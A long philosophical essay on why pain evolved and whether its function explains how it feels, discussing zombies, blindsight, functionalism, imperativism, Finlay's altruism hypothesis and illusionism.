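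De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, find the same gap in an argument by the philosopher Walter Veit. During the Cambrian explosion, between about 540 and 520 million years ago, animals evolved more complex bodies and could do many more things. Veit argues that they needed a common currency for choosing between these actions, and that conscious pleasure and pain provided it. De Weerd and Dung reply that the argument shows at most that animals needed the currency. Veit accepts that an unconscious currency could have worked, but thinks a conscious one was more efficient and probably easier to evolve. De Weerd and Dung point out that he gives no evidence for this, and that the fossil record could not provide any. They assume that consciousness has a function, and think that experiments on living people and animals are the way to find it.

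The by-product view also needs evidence. According to Mikhalevich, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that a by-product explanation is demanding because it has to identify the useful trait and show how development ties the by-product to it. Geometry provides such an explanation for the spandrels, but nobody has provided one for why pain hurts. Biologists often suspect that a complex and resource-intensive trait is an adaptation, since animals would tend to lose it if it did nothing for them. But Mikhalevich notes that there is no independent evidence that consciousness is complex or resource-intensive. The brain activity behind a pain uses energy, but its other effects might be useful enough to make up for that.

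A by-product can also acquire a use later, as the spaces in St Mark's did when artists covered them with mosaics. Feeling might have begun as an accident of how nervous systems work and then become part of how animals decide what to do. So proof that feeling began as a by-product would not show that it does nothing now.

### A faculty without a job

The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed". As far as anybody knows, he wrote, conscious minds could do everything they do just as well without being conscious. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, quotes Fodor and tries to answer him with a condition that at first seems to support his complaint.

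As a student in Cambridge, Humphrey worked with a monkey named Helen, whose primary visual cortex had been removed by his supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz. She seemed completely blind. Humphrey offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes, and within a week she was reaching for a flashing lamp. After seven years she could run through a room full of obstacles and find peanuts on the floor. Weiskrantz then tested a man known as DB, who had lost half his field of vision after brain surgery. DB insisted he saw nothing there, but when Weiskrantz asked him to guess, he could give the position and shape of objects. Weiskrantz called this *blindsight*.

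If DB was right about his own experience, seeing where something is does not require a visual sensation. But Humphrey emphasises that Helen stumbled about as if in the dark when she was upset or frightened, and that DB did not regard his correct guesses as his own seeing. Humphrey concludes that sensations give an animal a self, and a sense that what happens to this self matters.

Helen's surgery removed a large part of her visual system, so her lack of confidence may have come from poorer information rather than a lack of sensation. Fodor could also repeat his question about the new job. Engineers could give a robot a model of itself and make protecting that self its highest priority, and it is unclear why the robot would have to feel anything. Humphrey starts by assuming that something as surprising as consciousness can hardly be a by-product, which is what Fodor doubted.

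### The zombie objection

Philosophers usually use zombies to present a more exact form of Fodor's complaint. This form does not depend on any particular theory of what pain is for.

1. Whatever function pain has, we can describe it by its causes and effects. For example, damage causes a certain state, and that state makes the animal guard the wound, remember the place and give up a small reward to avoid going back.
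2. For any such description, we can conceive of a mechanism that fits it completely and involves no feeling.
3. The description therefore does not imply that the animal feels anything.
4. So discovering the function of pain would not, by itself, explain why pain hurts.

The Open University's robot Cog recoils from a poke in the eye but might feel nothing. If a critic objects that real pain does far more than this, engineers could make Cog shield the eye for a week, avoid the person who poked it, and put up with another poke only when its battery is nearly flat and that person is standing in front of the charger. Every improvement adds more causes and effects, so premise 2 applies to the improved robot too. A sufficiently elaborate Cog might feel pain, but nobody could deduce this from the engineers' description alone.

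The objection does not show that anyone could build the unfelt mechanism, that evolution could have produced it, or that feeling does nothing in us. The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), defend *conscious inessentialism*, the view that whatever an intelligent creature does consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. They conclude that we need to explain why consciousness evolved, which they call the hardest problem in the field. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) separates conscious inessentialism from epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no influence at all. Petrol engines are inessential to driving, because a car can run on an electric motor, but they still turn the wheels of the cars that have them.

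### Two replies to the zombies

Fitch and colleagues answer that any function unique to feeling would refute what they call the "zombic hunch", the intuition that a creature could behave just like us and feel nothing. If an animal had to feel a burn to learn to avoid fire, a creature that felt nothing would eventually behave differently from us by going back to the flames.

This argument is valid, but it works equally well in reverse. If a zombie could do everything we do, then no function is unique to feeling. The argument shows that the two claims conflict, so preferring one of them requires a separate reason. A defender of zombies will also object that the creature in the example is not a zombie. A zombie is by definition a complete duplicate of us, so if we learn to avoid fires, it does too.

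Fitch and colleagues admit that asking what feeling is for could seem to beg the question against zombies. They reply that accepting the zombie objection means giving up too soon. They compare consciousness to life, which people once attributed to a divine spark because no material process seemed able to explain it. The comparison is a reason for patience, but growth, reproduction and the other processes of life are things that organisms do, and biologists explained life by explaining how organisms do them. The zombie objection is about what would remain unexplained even after someone had explained everything an animal does.

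The reply is stronger against some versions of the intuition than others. Suppose experiments showed that no creature in our world could learn from a burn without feeling it. This would refute Fodor's suggestion that we could do just as well without consciousness, but not the philosopher David Chalmers's argument, which needs only the possibility of zombies under different laws of nature. Chalmers thinks that a physical duplicate of a person would be conscious under the actual laws, and no experiment in our world can test what is possible under different ones.

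Fitch and colleagues also offer some initial, direct evidence that consciousness has a function. Conditions that disturb consciousness, such as schizophrenia and dementia, clearly disrupt behaviour. But these conditions also disturb memory, attention and the brain itself, so someone who thinks that feelings do nothing would also expect behaviour to be disrupted.

In a quite different response, Moncoucy and colleagues accept that zombies are logically possible but deny that this matters to the history of life. This is a good answer to anyone who asks why an unfelt alarm did not evolve instead, since natural selection could not have favored an alarm that never arose.

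Moncoucy and colleagues' argument that unfelt versions of these abilities would need a different past is a weaker answer to the by-product view, which does not require that an unfelt alarm ever existed. In Sober's tube, every green ball can be small and every small ball green, yet colour does not affect which balls get through. Feeling could likewise accompany every alarm without contributing to what the alarm does. Moncoucy and colleagues assume that these abilities evolved by way of feeling, which is the point in dispute. They also argue that feelings are private signals of what is good or bad for an animal, but this supports the usefulness of the signals more directly than the need for them to be felt.

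So each reply relies on a premise that its opponents reject. So does the zombie objection if someone uses it to show that feelings have no effects, because conceiving of a creature that functions without feelings is no evidence about how we function.

### A function without causing behaviour

In *Making sense of feelings* (2024), the neuroscientist Key and the philosopher Brown reject the assumption, shared by most of these writers, that pain causes the behaviour we attribute to it. They still think pain is useful, because on their account a feeling *explains* behaviour to the animal that has it. A mouse's hunger, for example, is its awareness of what is making it look for food.

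Their theory borrows two ideas from research on motor control. A *forward model* is a circuit that predicts a process's output from its input. An *inverse model* infers the probable cause of a result. Weather forecasters use both when they infer what caused today's conditions and then predict tomorrow's.

Applied to someone who touches a hotplate, the theory has roughly these steps.

1. Signals from the skin, together with information about posture, vision and attention, drive an unconscious circuit that commands the arm to pull back.
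2. A forward model gets a copy of the same signals and predicts the command before the circuit has issued it.
3. An inverse model takes the predicted command and infers what must be driving it.
4. This inferred cause goes back to the first circuit, where it helps to adjust the movement. It also goes to other circuits, whose activity the person experiences as pain.

Key and Brown think that the unpleasantness refers to the cause of the withdrawal, roughly as a symbol refers to what it stands for. On their view, to be in pain is to be directly aware of why one is pulling away, even without putting the reason into words.

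Key and Brown take part of their evidence from brain surgery on patients who were awake. In a study by Desmurget and colleagues, weak stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move. Stronger stimulation made them believe they had moved when they had not. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made them move without wanting to or noticing. Key and Brown also cite four people with epilepsy who grimaced, twisted and screamed during seizures as if in pain, but felt no pain.

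These cases show that the feeling and the movement can occur separately, but not that the feeling has no influence when both are present. A mechanic can turn a car's wheels by hand with the steering disconnected, but a driver still uses the steering wheel to turn them. The movements during seizures also served no protective purpose, so they are a poor guide to how someone guards a real wound.

Key and Brown also argue from guarding, since a person may feel little pain while keeping a broken arm still. This suggests that the person is acting on a prediction that moving will make things worse. That seems right, but the person probably learned to expect this by moving the arm and finding that it hurt, so the earlier pain may have served its function even though the person feels little now.

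### Whether the hand moves before it hurts

Key and Brown also rely on timing, arguing that pain follows withdrawal and so cannot cause it. The evidence that withdrawal does not need pain is very strong. Morrison, Perini and Dunham (2013), in *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, note that anaesthetised animals still pull away from heat and pressure, and that heat-sensitive nerve fibres begin to fire at a skin temperature of about 38 to 42 °C, below the 45 °C or so at which tissue proteins begin to break down. The reflex can therefore prevent a burn.

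Researchers have shown that mice can withdraw a paw without involving the brain. *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry to drive protective responses* (2025) describes mice genetically modified so that shining light on a paw activated particular nerve fibres. The mice pulled the paw away within 20 to 25 milliseconds. After the experimenters cut the spinal cord partway down the back, the mice no longer reacted to a brush on their hind paws, but they still quickly withdrew and shook a paw when the light came on.

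The evidence about exactly when people feel pain is weaker. Key and Brown cite *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* (Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave electric shocks to the soles of 40 women's feet and recorded the response of a shin muscle. In 382 reflexes that came with pain, the muscle responded after about 96 milliseconds on average. But the women rated each shock afterwards, so the experiment didn't measure when they felt the pain.

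In the same experiment, the researchers recorded a further 63 leg reflexes to shocks that the women did not rate as painful. Of these, 58 came from the 20 healthy women, who also had 166 reflexes to painful shocks, so about a quarter of the healthy women's reflexes occurred without pain.

People can also feel pain without a withdrawal reflex. In *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization* (2026), researchers blocked mainly the thickest, fastest nerve fibres in healthy volunteers. The volunteers no longer had a withdrawal reflex to painful pressure, but they still felt some pain.

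The order is clearest for the slow, burning pain that follows the first sharp one. Thin fibres without insulation carry its signal at roughly one metre per second, so a signal from the sole has travelled only about ten centimetres by the time the shin muscle responds. The difference in speed between fast and slow fibres is large enough that experimenters can tell from people's reaction times which kind carried a signal, according to *Thermal Detection Thresholds of Aδ- and C-Fibre Afferents Activated by Brief CO2 Laser Pulses* (2012). The gap between reflex and pain must be much smaller for the first sharp pain, because fast fibres contribute to both.

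This shows that pain does not cause the initial jerk, but it leaves open what pain does over the next minute or month. Morrison and colleagues argue that reflexes deal with only the first moments of an injury, and that the brain then has to work out what to do, taking into account context, memory and even the reflex that has just happened. Pain that comes too late to cause the reflex can still be useful by influencing what the animal does next.

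Key and Brown's own theory seems to need an influence of this later kind. They imagine a "half-zombie" that is aware of its behaviour but has no feelings to explain it. It finds itself writhing and grimacing, and wastes so much effort trying to work out why that it neglects actions that might save its life. If so, pain changes what an animal does by sparing it this effort. Selection could not favour an explanation that never affected behaviour. So their claim is only that pain does not cause the movement it comes with. On their theory, pain still improves what the animal does overall.

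The theory also does not show that the explanation has to be felt. An unfelt record reading "arm withdrawn because of a burn on the left palm" would spare the half-zombie the same effort. Key and Brown do not try to explain how brain circuits generate feelings. In the theory's fourth step, the inferred cause helps adjust the movement by one route and becomes conscious by another. If the pain is the inferred cause, it does help control behaviour, contrary to what Key and Brown say. If the pain is only the inferred cause becoming conscious, correcting the movement gives it no function.

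### Needed, used or only present

Someone who says that pain has to hurt to do its job might mean one of three things. The first is that feeling is needed, so no unfelt mechanism could do the same job. The second is that our ancestors used feeling, although something else might have worked. The third and weakest is that feeling was only present alongside whatever did the job. De Weerd and Dung object that Veit's argument can establish at most the third claim.

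The three claims predict different results in two tests. In one, researchers would remove people's feeling of pain but keep the damage signal and the information it carries. In the other, they would find or build something that never feels and give it every task that pain helps animals do.

| Claim about feeling | People with the signal but no feeling | Something that never feels |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Protect themselves less well | Always fails at some tasks |
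| Used | Protect themselves less well | Might succeed at all of them |
| Only present | Protect themselves as well as before | Might succeed at all of them |

A single success in the second test would refute the claim that feeling is needed, but only if the researchers knew that the successful machine felt nothing, which they could not infer from its success. Berg, who thinks that learning from reward already involves feeling, would say that a machine that learned to protect itself had felt something. Failures would be easier to interpret, but many designs would have to fail before anyone could blame the lack of feeling rather than poor engineering.

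The first test comes closest to repainting Sober's balls, and researchers can carry out partial versions of it. De Weerd and Dung suggest looking for a brain mechanism that handles trade-offs and checking whether it is more active when people report perceiving a stimulus than when they don't notice the same stimulus. If the mechanism worked equally well either way, conscious perception would probably not be contributing to that task. The experiments in which people failed to learn from hidden symbols are close to this test, but the researchers hid only the cue, and people still had the feeling of winning or losing.

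Decisions about money may be a case in which a feeling is present without affecting the choice. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (2026) discusses research by Bechara and colleagues, who argued that emotional reactions guided people's choices in a gambling game before the players had any conscious hunch. The same reaction might then drive the choice and, separately, produce the feeling. To test this, experimenters would have to block the stage that produces the feeling. If people still chose just as well, the feeling was not helping them with that game, though it might still help with slower decisions, such as whether to play again next week.

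These tests rely on people's reports, which can be wrong. Moods can affect people's judgement without their noticing, and Mikhalevich points out that researchers disagree about what this means. Someone who fails to recognise a bad mood may still be feeling it. So if an experiment seemed to show protection without pain, the participants could have felt pain without reporting it.

The last difficulty would remain even if people reported their feelings perfectly. Feelings seem to depend on brain activity, so any drug or injury that removes a feeling also changes the brain. If people then stopped protecting themselves, an epiphenomenalist could always attribute this to the change in the brain. Experiments can show whether people need the brain activity that accompanies feeling in order to protect themselves. If they do, experiments still cannot show that the feeling itself contributes, unless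 the feeling and the activity are the same thing.

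## Whether the function of pain shows what pain is

Even if researchers proved that natural selection favoured pain because it hurts, they would know what pain is for but not necessarily what it is. A kidney and a dialysis machine both clean blood, but they are built very differently. Similarly, the function of pain might not determine how pain feels, how intense it is, what message it carries or which creatures have it.

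### A madman and a Martian

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis described two imaginary beings who are both in pain. One is a madman whose pain feels like ours but has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. The other is a Martian who tries to escape pain exactly as we do but has a hydraulic mind and no neurons. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

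*Functionalism* defines a mental state by what causes it and what it does. In its simplest form, it implies that the Martian is in pain but the madman isn't. The theory that pain is a particular process in the human brain implies the reverse. Lewis combined the two theories so that both the Martian and the madman count as being in pain. He proposed that "pain" refers to whatever state does the job of pain in a given population, usually a species. In humans this is some brain process, and in Martians it is the swelling of the cavities. The madman is in pain because he has the brain process that does the job in other people.

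This makes the madman's pain depend on what happens to other people. If a plague killed everyone except people like him, his brain process would no longer do the job of pain in the living population. He might then stop being in pain, though nothing in his brain had changed.

A functionalist could avoid this problem by defining pain as whatever state has the right function, where a state's function is what it was selected for in past generations. A deformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured hearts that pumped. In the same sense, the madman's brain process has the function of protecting him. But under this definition, a creature without ancestors could never be in pain. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact copy of a person. If the copy burned its hand, it would scream and run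 for cold water. It is hard to believe that the copy would feel nothing just because it had no evolutionary history.

Some critics complain that functionalists discuss what pain does and forget how it feels. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) replies that pain *is* a feeling, so a theory of which states are pains is already a theory of which states feel painful. That seems right, but it helps functionalism only if a state's function is what makes it a pain. Evolution cannot establish this, because an epiphenomenalist can accept the whole history of how the warning state evolved and still deny that this state is the feeling.

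Lewis therefore has to answer an argument that does not involve evolution. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, cannot learn what it tastes like from any number of lectures on chemistry and the brain, so tasting it seems to provide information that the lectures leave out. Lewis admits that such information would defeat his view if it existed, but he argues that tasting Vegemite provides abilities instead. People who have tasted it can recognise and imagine the taste, and can predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

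Lewis compares this to a machine that stores descriptions of patterns but can recognise a pattern only after making a template from an example. If the machine already has a complete description of a pattern, showing it an example gives it the ability to recognise the pattern but no new information.

Suppose that Maya, the woman in Mørch's thought experiment, had learned everything about the causes and effects of pain before her cure. When she steps on the nail, Lewis would say that she gains the ability to recognise and imagine pain. His opponents would say that she also learns a fact, namely what other people had been going through. Whether a complete account of pain's function would be a complete account of pain depends on which side is right, and knowing why pain evolved does not settle that.

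### Matching pain to the brain

The philosopher Joseph Levine argued in 1983 that there is an *explanatory gap* between the brain and experience. Even if pain always occurs when certain nerve fibres fire, nothing about the firing seems to explain why it feels like pain and not like something else. Polger and Sufka (2004) reply in *Closing the Gap on Pain* that the gap would close if pain were identical to a brain process. They compare this to gold, since nobody who accepts atomic theory wonders why gold has atomic number 79.

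To justify an identity for pain, they match its features one by one with features of the nervous system.

| Feature of pain | What Polger and Sufka match it with |
|---|---|
| Whether it comes from pressure, heat or chemicals | Different types of receptor |
| Intensity | The amount of activity in the nerve fibres |
| A sharp pain followed by a dull one | Faster and slower fibres |
| Location | Maps of the body in the somatosensory cortex |
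| Unpleasantness | Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex |
| Pain from a light touch after an injury | Touch fibres that have begun to act like pain fibres |

In one experiment, people held their hands in painfully hot water. Hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant they found the pain but not how intense they judged it to be. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the unpleasantness.

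These matches explain much about how one pain differs from another, but less about why any of the activity hurts. Five increasing levels of activity fit a range from mild to excruciating pain, but they would fit a range from mild to ecstatic pleasure equally well. Polger and Sufka answer that the identities depend on one another and on an unfinished general theory of how nervous systems work. Similarly, a chemist could have been justified in believing that uranium was the element with some particular atomic number before anyone knew the number.

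The comparison with uranium depends on neuroscience eventually identifying what pain is physically, as chemistry did for the elements. Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson object that identifying pain with something physical is not enough, because someone would also have to be able to work out what the feeling is from the physical facts. Polger and Sufka say they are not convinced and set the objection aside.

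They concede that evolutionary theory does not by itself imply that pain is a brain process, since people who believe in the explanatory gap accept evolution too. They treat evolution as background: whatever pain is, it must be something organisms could have evolved. They also don't think every pain is useful. In their view, chronic pain is a by-product of the nervous system's ability to change, which is very useful in other ways.

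If chronic pain has no useful effect, then having a useful effect is not what makes a state hurt. Even if chronic pain is ordinary pain gone wrong, much as an irregular heartbeat is a heartbeat gone wrong, the useful pain and the useless one must share something else that makes them both painful, perhaps the brain process. That answer works for human beings, but if pain simply is activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, then Lewis's Martian, who has no such cortex, has never been in pain.

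### How much it has to hurt

In *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, McGinn imagines creatures much like us who suffer far more from the same injuries. A stubbed toe hurts them as much as a hard hammer blow would hurt us, and they spend a week in bed. We would think their designer had done a bad job. McGinn then asks whether we are so different, since he would avoid fire even if burns hurt half as much. Pain also seems excessive compared with pleasure, since animals eat berries without needing to feel ecstasy.

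McGinn tentatively answers that severe pain works like an insurance policy. A headmaster who threatens twenty lashes for playing near an electrified railway line seems cruel until we learn that several children have died there and milder punishments have not kept the others away. A broken leg usually kills a wild animal, so the smoke-detector principle applies to the severity of pain as well as to false alarms. Missing a few berries is rarely fatal, which may be why pleasure is less extreme. The agony of McGinn's creatures would make more sense if they could easily die of a graze.

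This explains why the motive to avoid injury should be strong compared with other motives, but not how intense the feeling has to be. In the earlier beehive example, after many stings, the animal left the honey when it was moderately hungry (6 − 12 = −6) and ate when it was starving (15 − 12 = 3).

If only the animal's pain became ten times as strong, it would leave even when starving (15 − 120 = −105) and might die, so selection would act against the change. But if everything became ten times as strong, including hunger and the pleasure of honey, the totals would be 60 − 120 = −60 and 150 − 120 = 30, and the animal would make the same choices as before. Selection would then favor neither this animal nor the original, even if this one felt ten times as much pain and pleasure.

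However, brains make random errors. If the errors are typically about 5, they will often turn a total of 3 negative, but hardly ever a total of 30. Selection may therefore favour signals that are large compared with the errors. But this only makes the signals large relative to another quantity in the brain, and it leaves open how much a signal of a given size hurts.

A functionalist will say that an animal with everything multiplied by ten is no different from the original, because nothing about how its states work has changed. Klein and Martínez, in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, develop an account that supports this answer. They hold that a pain is a command to protect part of the body, and that its intensity is part of what it commands. They write the content of a command as

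⟨W, ≽⟩,

where W is the set of possible situations in which someone carries out the command, and ≽ ranks all possible situations from better to worse. A pain in the foot is more intense than a pain in the hand if both commands rank looking after the foot at the expense of the hand above the reverse.

They compare this to Autovon, an American telephone network from the Cold War, on which callers could press an extra key to give a call a higher priority. When the lines were full, an urgent call cut off a routine one. The priority level did not indicate what the call was for, so the White House could have used the highest level for a trivial call.

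On this account, one pain can also be twice as intense as another, if avoiding it is worth four units of some good and avoiding the other is worth two. Klein and Martínez leave open whether people's pains have this structure, but they suspect that pains can only be ranked from weaker to stronger, because a scale with meaningful ratios needs a zero, and a pain of zero intensity would not be a pain.

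If Klein and Martínez are right, natural selection can set how intense an animal's pain is by setting what the animal gives up to avoid it. If all of an animal's motives became ten times stronger, it would still rank its options the same way, so on this account its pain would be no more intense. Anyone who thinks two creatures could make all the same sacrifices while one suffered more has to reject the account.

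The hot water experiment also suggests that pain has two kinds of intensity. Soland argues in *Pain Intensities* that a theory of pain needs to account for both sensory and affective intensity, because hypnotic suggestion can change affective intensity without changing sensory intensity. A ranking of priorities fits affective intensity fairly well, but it is less clear how such a ranking could explain a burning sensation that stays just as strong while the person minds it less.

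### A report or a command

Many philosophers have assumed that the function of pain is to inform an animal about damage to its body. Klein (2015), in *Imperativism*, argues that pain does not directly inform us of anything. He gives every pain the form

Keep B from E (with priority P)!

where B is a part of the body, E is a type of action and P is the ranking. An aching ankle means "Keep this ankle from bearing weight!" and a burn means "Keep this patch of skin from contact!" People can obey or disobey a command, but a command is not true or false. So pain in an amputated hand isn't a mistaken report. It resembles the order "Close the door!" in a room that has no door.

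Klein's view fits the fact that people often don't know why they hurt. Someone whose back starts to ache while lifting a heavy weight may be injured, about to be injured or just tired. The cause is unclear, but they should obviously stop. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2015) support this view with a model of signals inside an animal, concluding that the content of pain is mostly a command.

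In *The Function of Pain*, Casser gives a different reason to doubt that pain's function is to inform. All the senses discard some information. We don't taste our own saliva, and if we keep our eyes fixed on one point in a drawing, the rest may fade from view. Casser calls this *filtering*, because it removes what is irrelevant or no longer new. But the nervous system also has *gates* that can stop pain completely, even when an injury is new and important.

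Most of the Israeli soldiers interviewed after traumatic amputations in the Yom Kippur War said the injury had been painless at first. For some, the pain took up to nine hours to start. A machine-shop foreman who lost his foot in an accident also felt no pain and said, "Well, there goes my holiday." Casser points out that if vision could be blocked in this way, we would sometimes not see.

Someone might reply that pain first evolved to inform animals and acquired another use later. Casser says that nobody has produced evidence for this, and that it is unclear how anyone could, since nobody knows when pain began. Researchers have found mechanisms that suppress damage signals in mammals, birds, amphibians, fish and arthropods, and some of these mechanisms may be half a billion years old. This is some evidence against the reply, though Casser accepts that it is not conclusive.

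The argument is good evidence that pain does more than inform. The foreman knew he had lost his foot, so suppressing the pain did not deprive him of that information. It spared him the distress and prevented whatever the pain would have made him do. But something whose main function is to inform can still need silencing in an emergency. Hospital staff may turn off an alarm during a difficult operation because the noise distracts the surgeon.

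Klein's account also has difficulty explaining why the nervous system has gates that suppress pain. If every pain carries a priority, the command to run from a lion could override the command to rest a broken ankle, and the nervous system would not need to suppress the pain. The suppression makes more sense if pain interferes even when the animal has more important things to do. Casser warns that those who think pain is a command also need to check their assumptions about its function.

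Other critics think the commands in Klein's theory explain too little about pain. In *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*, Coninx argues that the theory cannot supply a command that meets its own requirements. For example, the same back pain may call for rest one week and exercise the next. In *The Imperative View of Pain*, Bain argues that pain must be more than a command, because in cases such as asymbolia some components of pain occur without others. He adds that a command cannot even explain why pain is unpleasant.

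Klein draws on theories of authority to explain such cases. A command motivates people only if they accept the authority of whoever gives it, and people normally accept their body's commands without thinking. Someone with asymbolia may still get the command but no longer accept it. This makes the view more plausible, but acceptance now explains much of what pain's unpleasantness was supposed to explain. Klein would also have to explain why accepting the command hurts, since people can accept a doctor's order without feeling much.

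One might also object that cancer pain and many headaches command nothing useful. Klein replies in a later *Imperativism* post that any evolved system is messy and sometimes goes wrong. That is a fair answer, but people who think that pain informs can explain false reports the same way.

In a comment on Klein's first post, a reader named Gualtiero raised a more basic difficulty. Philosophers assign different contents to the same pain, and he asked whether there was any independent way to tell who was right. Klein answered that he tries to give a coherent account of pain's biological role, the experimental findings and the ways pain breaks down. He therefore treats the function of pain as only part of the evidence for a pain's content.

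### Pain as a cry for help

McGinn was puzzled that animals in pain grimace and cry out, since this may show a predator that they are weak. In *The pain of altruism*, Finlay and Syal (2014) suggest that humans had more to gain from showing pain because our ancestors were more likely to survive if they asked for help, and that this is why people feel pain in situations that other primates do not find painful.

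Their main example is childbirth. Delivering a baby can damage tissue and kill the mother, but the earlier widening of the cervix does neither. Finlay argues that the widening hurts because it predicts a dangerous event for which the mother will need help. *Uniquely human 'pain of altruism' recruits help in childbirth* (Segelken, 2015) reports that Finlay got the idea in Brazil, where she worked beside a recovery room for owl monkeys that had had caesarean sections. Within hours, the monkeys were climbing around and eating heartily. After her own two caesareans, Finlay had needed days or weeks to do the same.

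Other research supports part of this. The review article *Pain* notes that people have rarely seen animals help a wounded member of their species, except for parents helping their young, so an animal that cries out may gain nothing by it. *Pain expressiveness and altruistic behavior* describes simulations in which showing pain was a workable strategy when it took little energy, when helping put little burden on the helper and did a lot of good, and when injuries were fairly rare. It also worked better if others might ignore an injured individual but would not exploit it. Small groups of early humans may often have met these conditions.

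But this only explains why people should *show* more pain than other animals do. Louder cries could have evolved without people feeling any more pain. A monkey that sits up after surgery might be in great pain and have good reason to hide it. Finlay's proposal needs the further claim that feeling more pain was the easiest way to get people to show more. That is plausible, because someone who is really suffering doesn't have to pretend for days, but the monkeys' behavior isn't evidence for it.

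If Finlay is right, the same pain can have several functions. A toothache may be a sign of decay, and it also discourages chewing on that side and makes people complain until somebody takes them to a dentist. It feels the same whichever benefit mattered most to our ancestors. So nobody can discover which function it was selected for just by attending to how it feels, and knowing that function would not be enough to work out how it feels.

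### From behaviour to feeling in other creatures

We can observe how other creatures avoid harm, but not what they feel. When a mouse guards a wound and gives up some food to avoid the place where it got hurt, most people conclude that it is in pain. They conclude this partly because mice have nociceptors, a spinal cord and a brain that resemble ours, since both species inherited them from a common ancestor. If these structures produce pain in us, they probably produce it in mice too.

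This inference works even if feeling is a by-product. The small balls in Sober's toy are all green, so another small ball from the same factory is probably green too, even though its colour doesn't help it through the holes. But a small ball from another factory could be any colour and still fall through.

Evolution and engineering often find different ways to do the same job, such as a bird's wings and a helicopter's rotors. Seeing something fly is good evidence that it can produce enough lift, but not that it has feathers. Similarly, seeing a creature avoid harm flexibly is good evidence that it can detect damage, remember it and weigh it against other things. It is weaker evidence of feeling if the creature's machinery is very different from ours.

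To see how much weaker, suppose that a mouse, an octopus and a robot all avoid harm equally well. Let w be the probability that anything that does the whole job of pain feels pain. Otherwise, assume that only creatures with a certain mechanism feel pain, and let s be the probability that a given creature has it. The probability that the creature feels pain is then

w + (1 − w)s.

Purely for illustration, suppose s is 0.9 for the mouse, 0.3 for the octopus, and 0 for the robot. The octopus's ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago.

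| Probability that the job is enough for feeling | Mouse | Octopus | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The answer for the mouse hardly depends on whether functionalism is true, while the answer for the robot depends entirely on it. Someone who accepts Berg's identity claim would use a high value of w for a robot that learns from reward, but their confidence would come from that claim and not from watching the robot.

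It is also hard to say what counts as the same mechanism. Wings and rotors look different, but both produce lift by pushing air downwards. A bumblebee that weighs heat against sugar has a brain very unlike ours, but the two brains may be doing the same thing if described generally enough. We don't know whether feeling depends on details such as the type of neuron or on a more general pattern that insects and machines might share. An identity as specific as Polger and Sufka's would rule out pain in octopuses, which have no anterior cingulate cortex, while a more general one might allow it in some robots.

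A creature's behaviour can also make us underestimate its pain, as it would with Lewis's madman. If Finlay is right, an animal that never gets help has little reason to cry out. *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that species that aren't social would feel less pain. But Finlay's proposal is about an increase in human pain beyond what other primates feel. A solitary animal with a broken leg still has to rest it, so it could feel as much pain as protecting the leg requires without crying out.

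### If the private feeling is an illusion

The argument so far assumes that pain has a felt quality, and that we need to explain how this quality relates to pain's function. *Illusionists*, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, deny that pain has such a quality in the sense philosophers usually intend. On their view, people who burn a hand are in a state that seizes their attention, distresses them and makes them protect the hand. Their brain monitors this state in a simplified way, which leads them to judge that they have a private, indescribable feeling. Frankish argues that this judgement is mistaken, though the distress is real.

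This changes what an account of pain's evolution has to explain. Earlier arguments about flexible behaviour already explain fairly well why animals have states that hold their attention and drive them to protect themselves. The account must also explain why people are disposed to make the mistaken judgement. A rough summary of what the brain is doing may be more useful than a detailed one, or people who sincerely believe they are suffering something indescribable may be better at getting help. Or the disposition may have no function and result from the limits of what a brain can find out about itself.

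Illusionism also makes it less surprising that harmful things feel bad. If people judge their feelings by monitoring states that drive avoidance, they will naturally judge those feelings to be bad. Illusionists therefore don't need a law of nature that connects avoidance with unpleasantness. A zombie would make the same judgements for the same reasons, so illusionists see no difference between zombies and us that evolution would have to explain.

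The usual objection to illusionism is that pain cannot be an illusion, because if something seems to hurt, it hurts. An illusionist can agree that it hurts and say that hurting consists in the distress, the demand for attention and the urge to make it stop. The objector will feel that this leaves out the hurting itself. Illusionists reply that people are disposed to react this way, as their theory predicts. This reply is consistent, but it means that our conviction that something is missing cannot count as evidence for either side until someone explains where the conviction comes from.

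Other animals, such as mice, may be distressed and have an urge to escape without ever forming judgements about their own experience. If so, they are not under any illusion, but an illusionist can still say that they are suffering.
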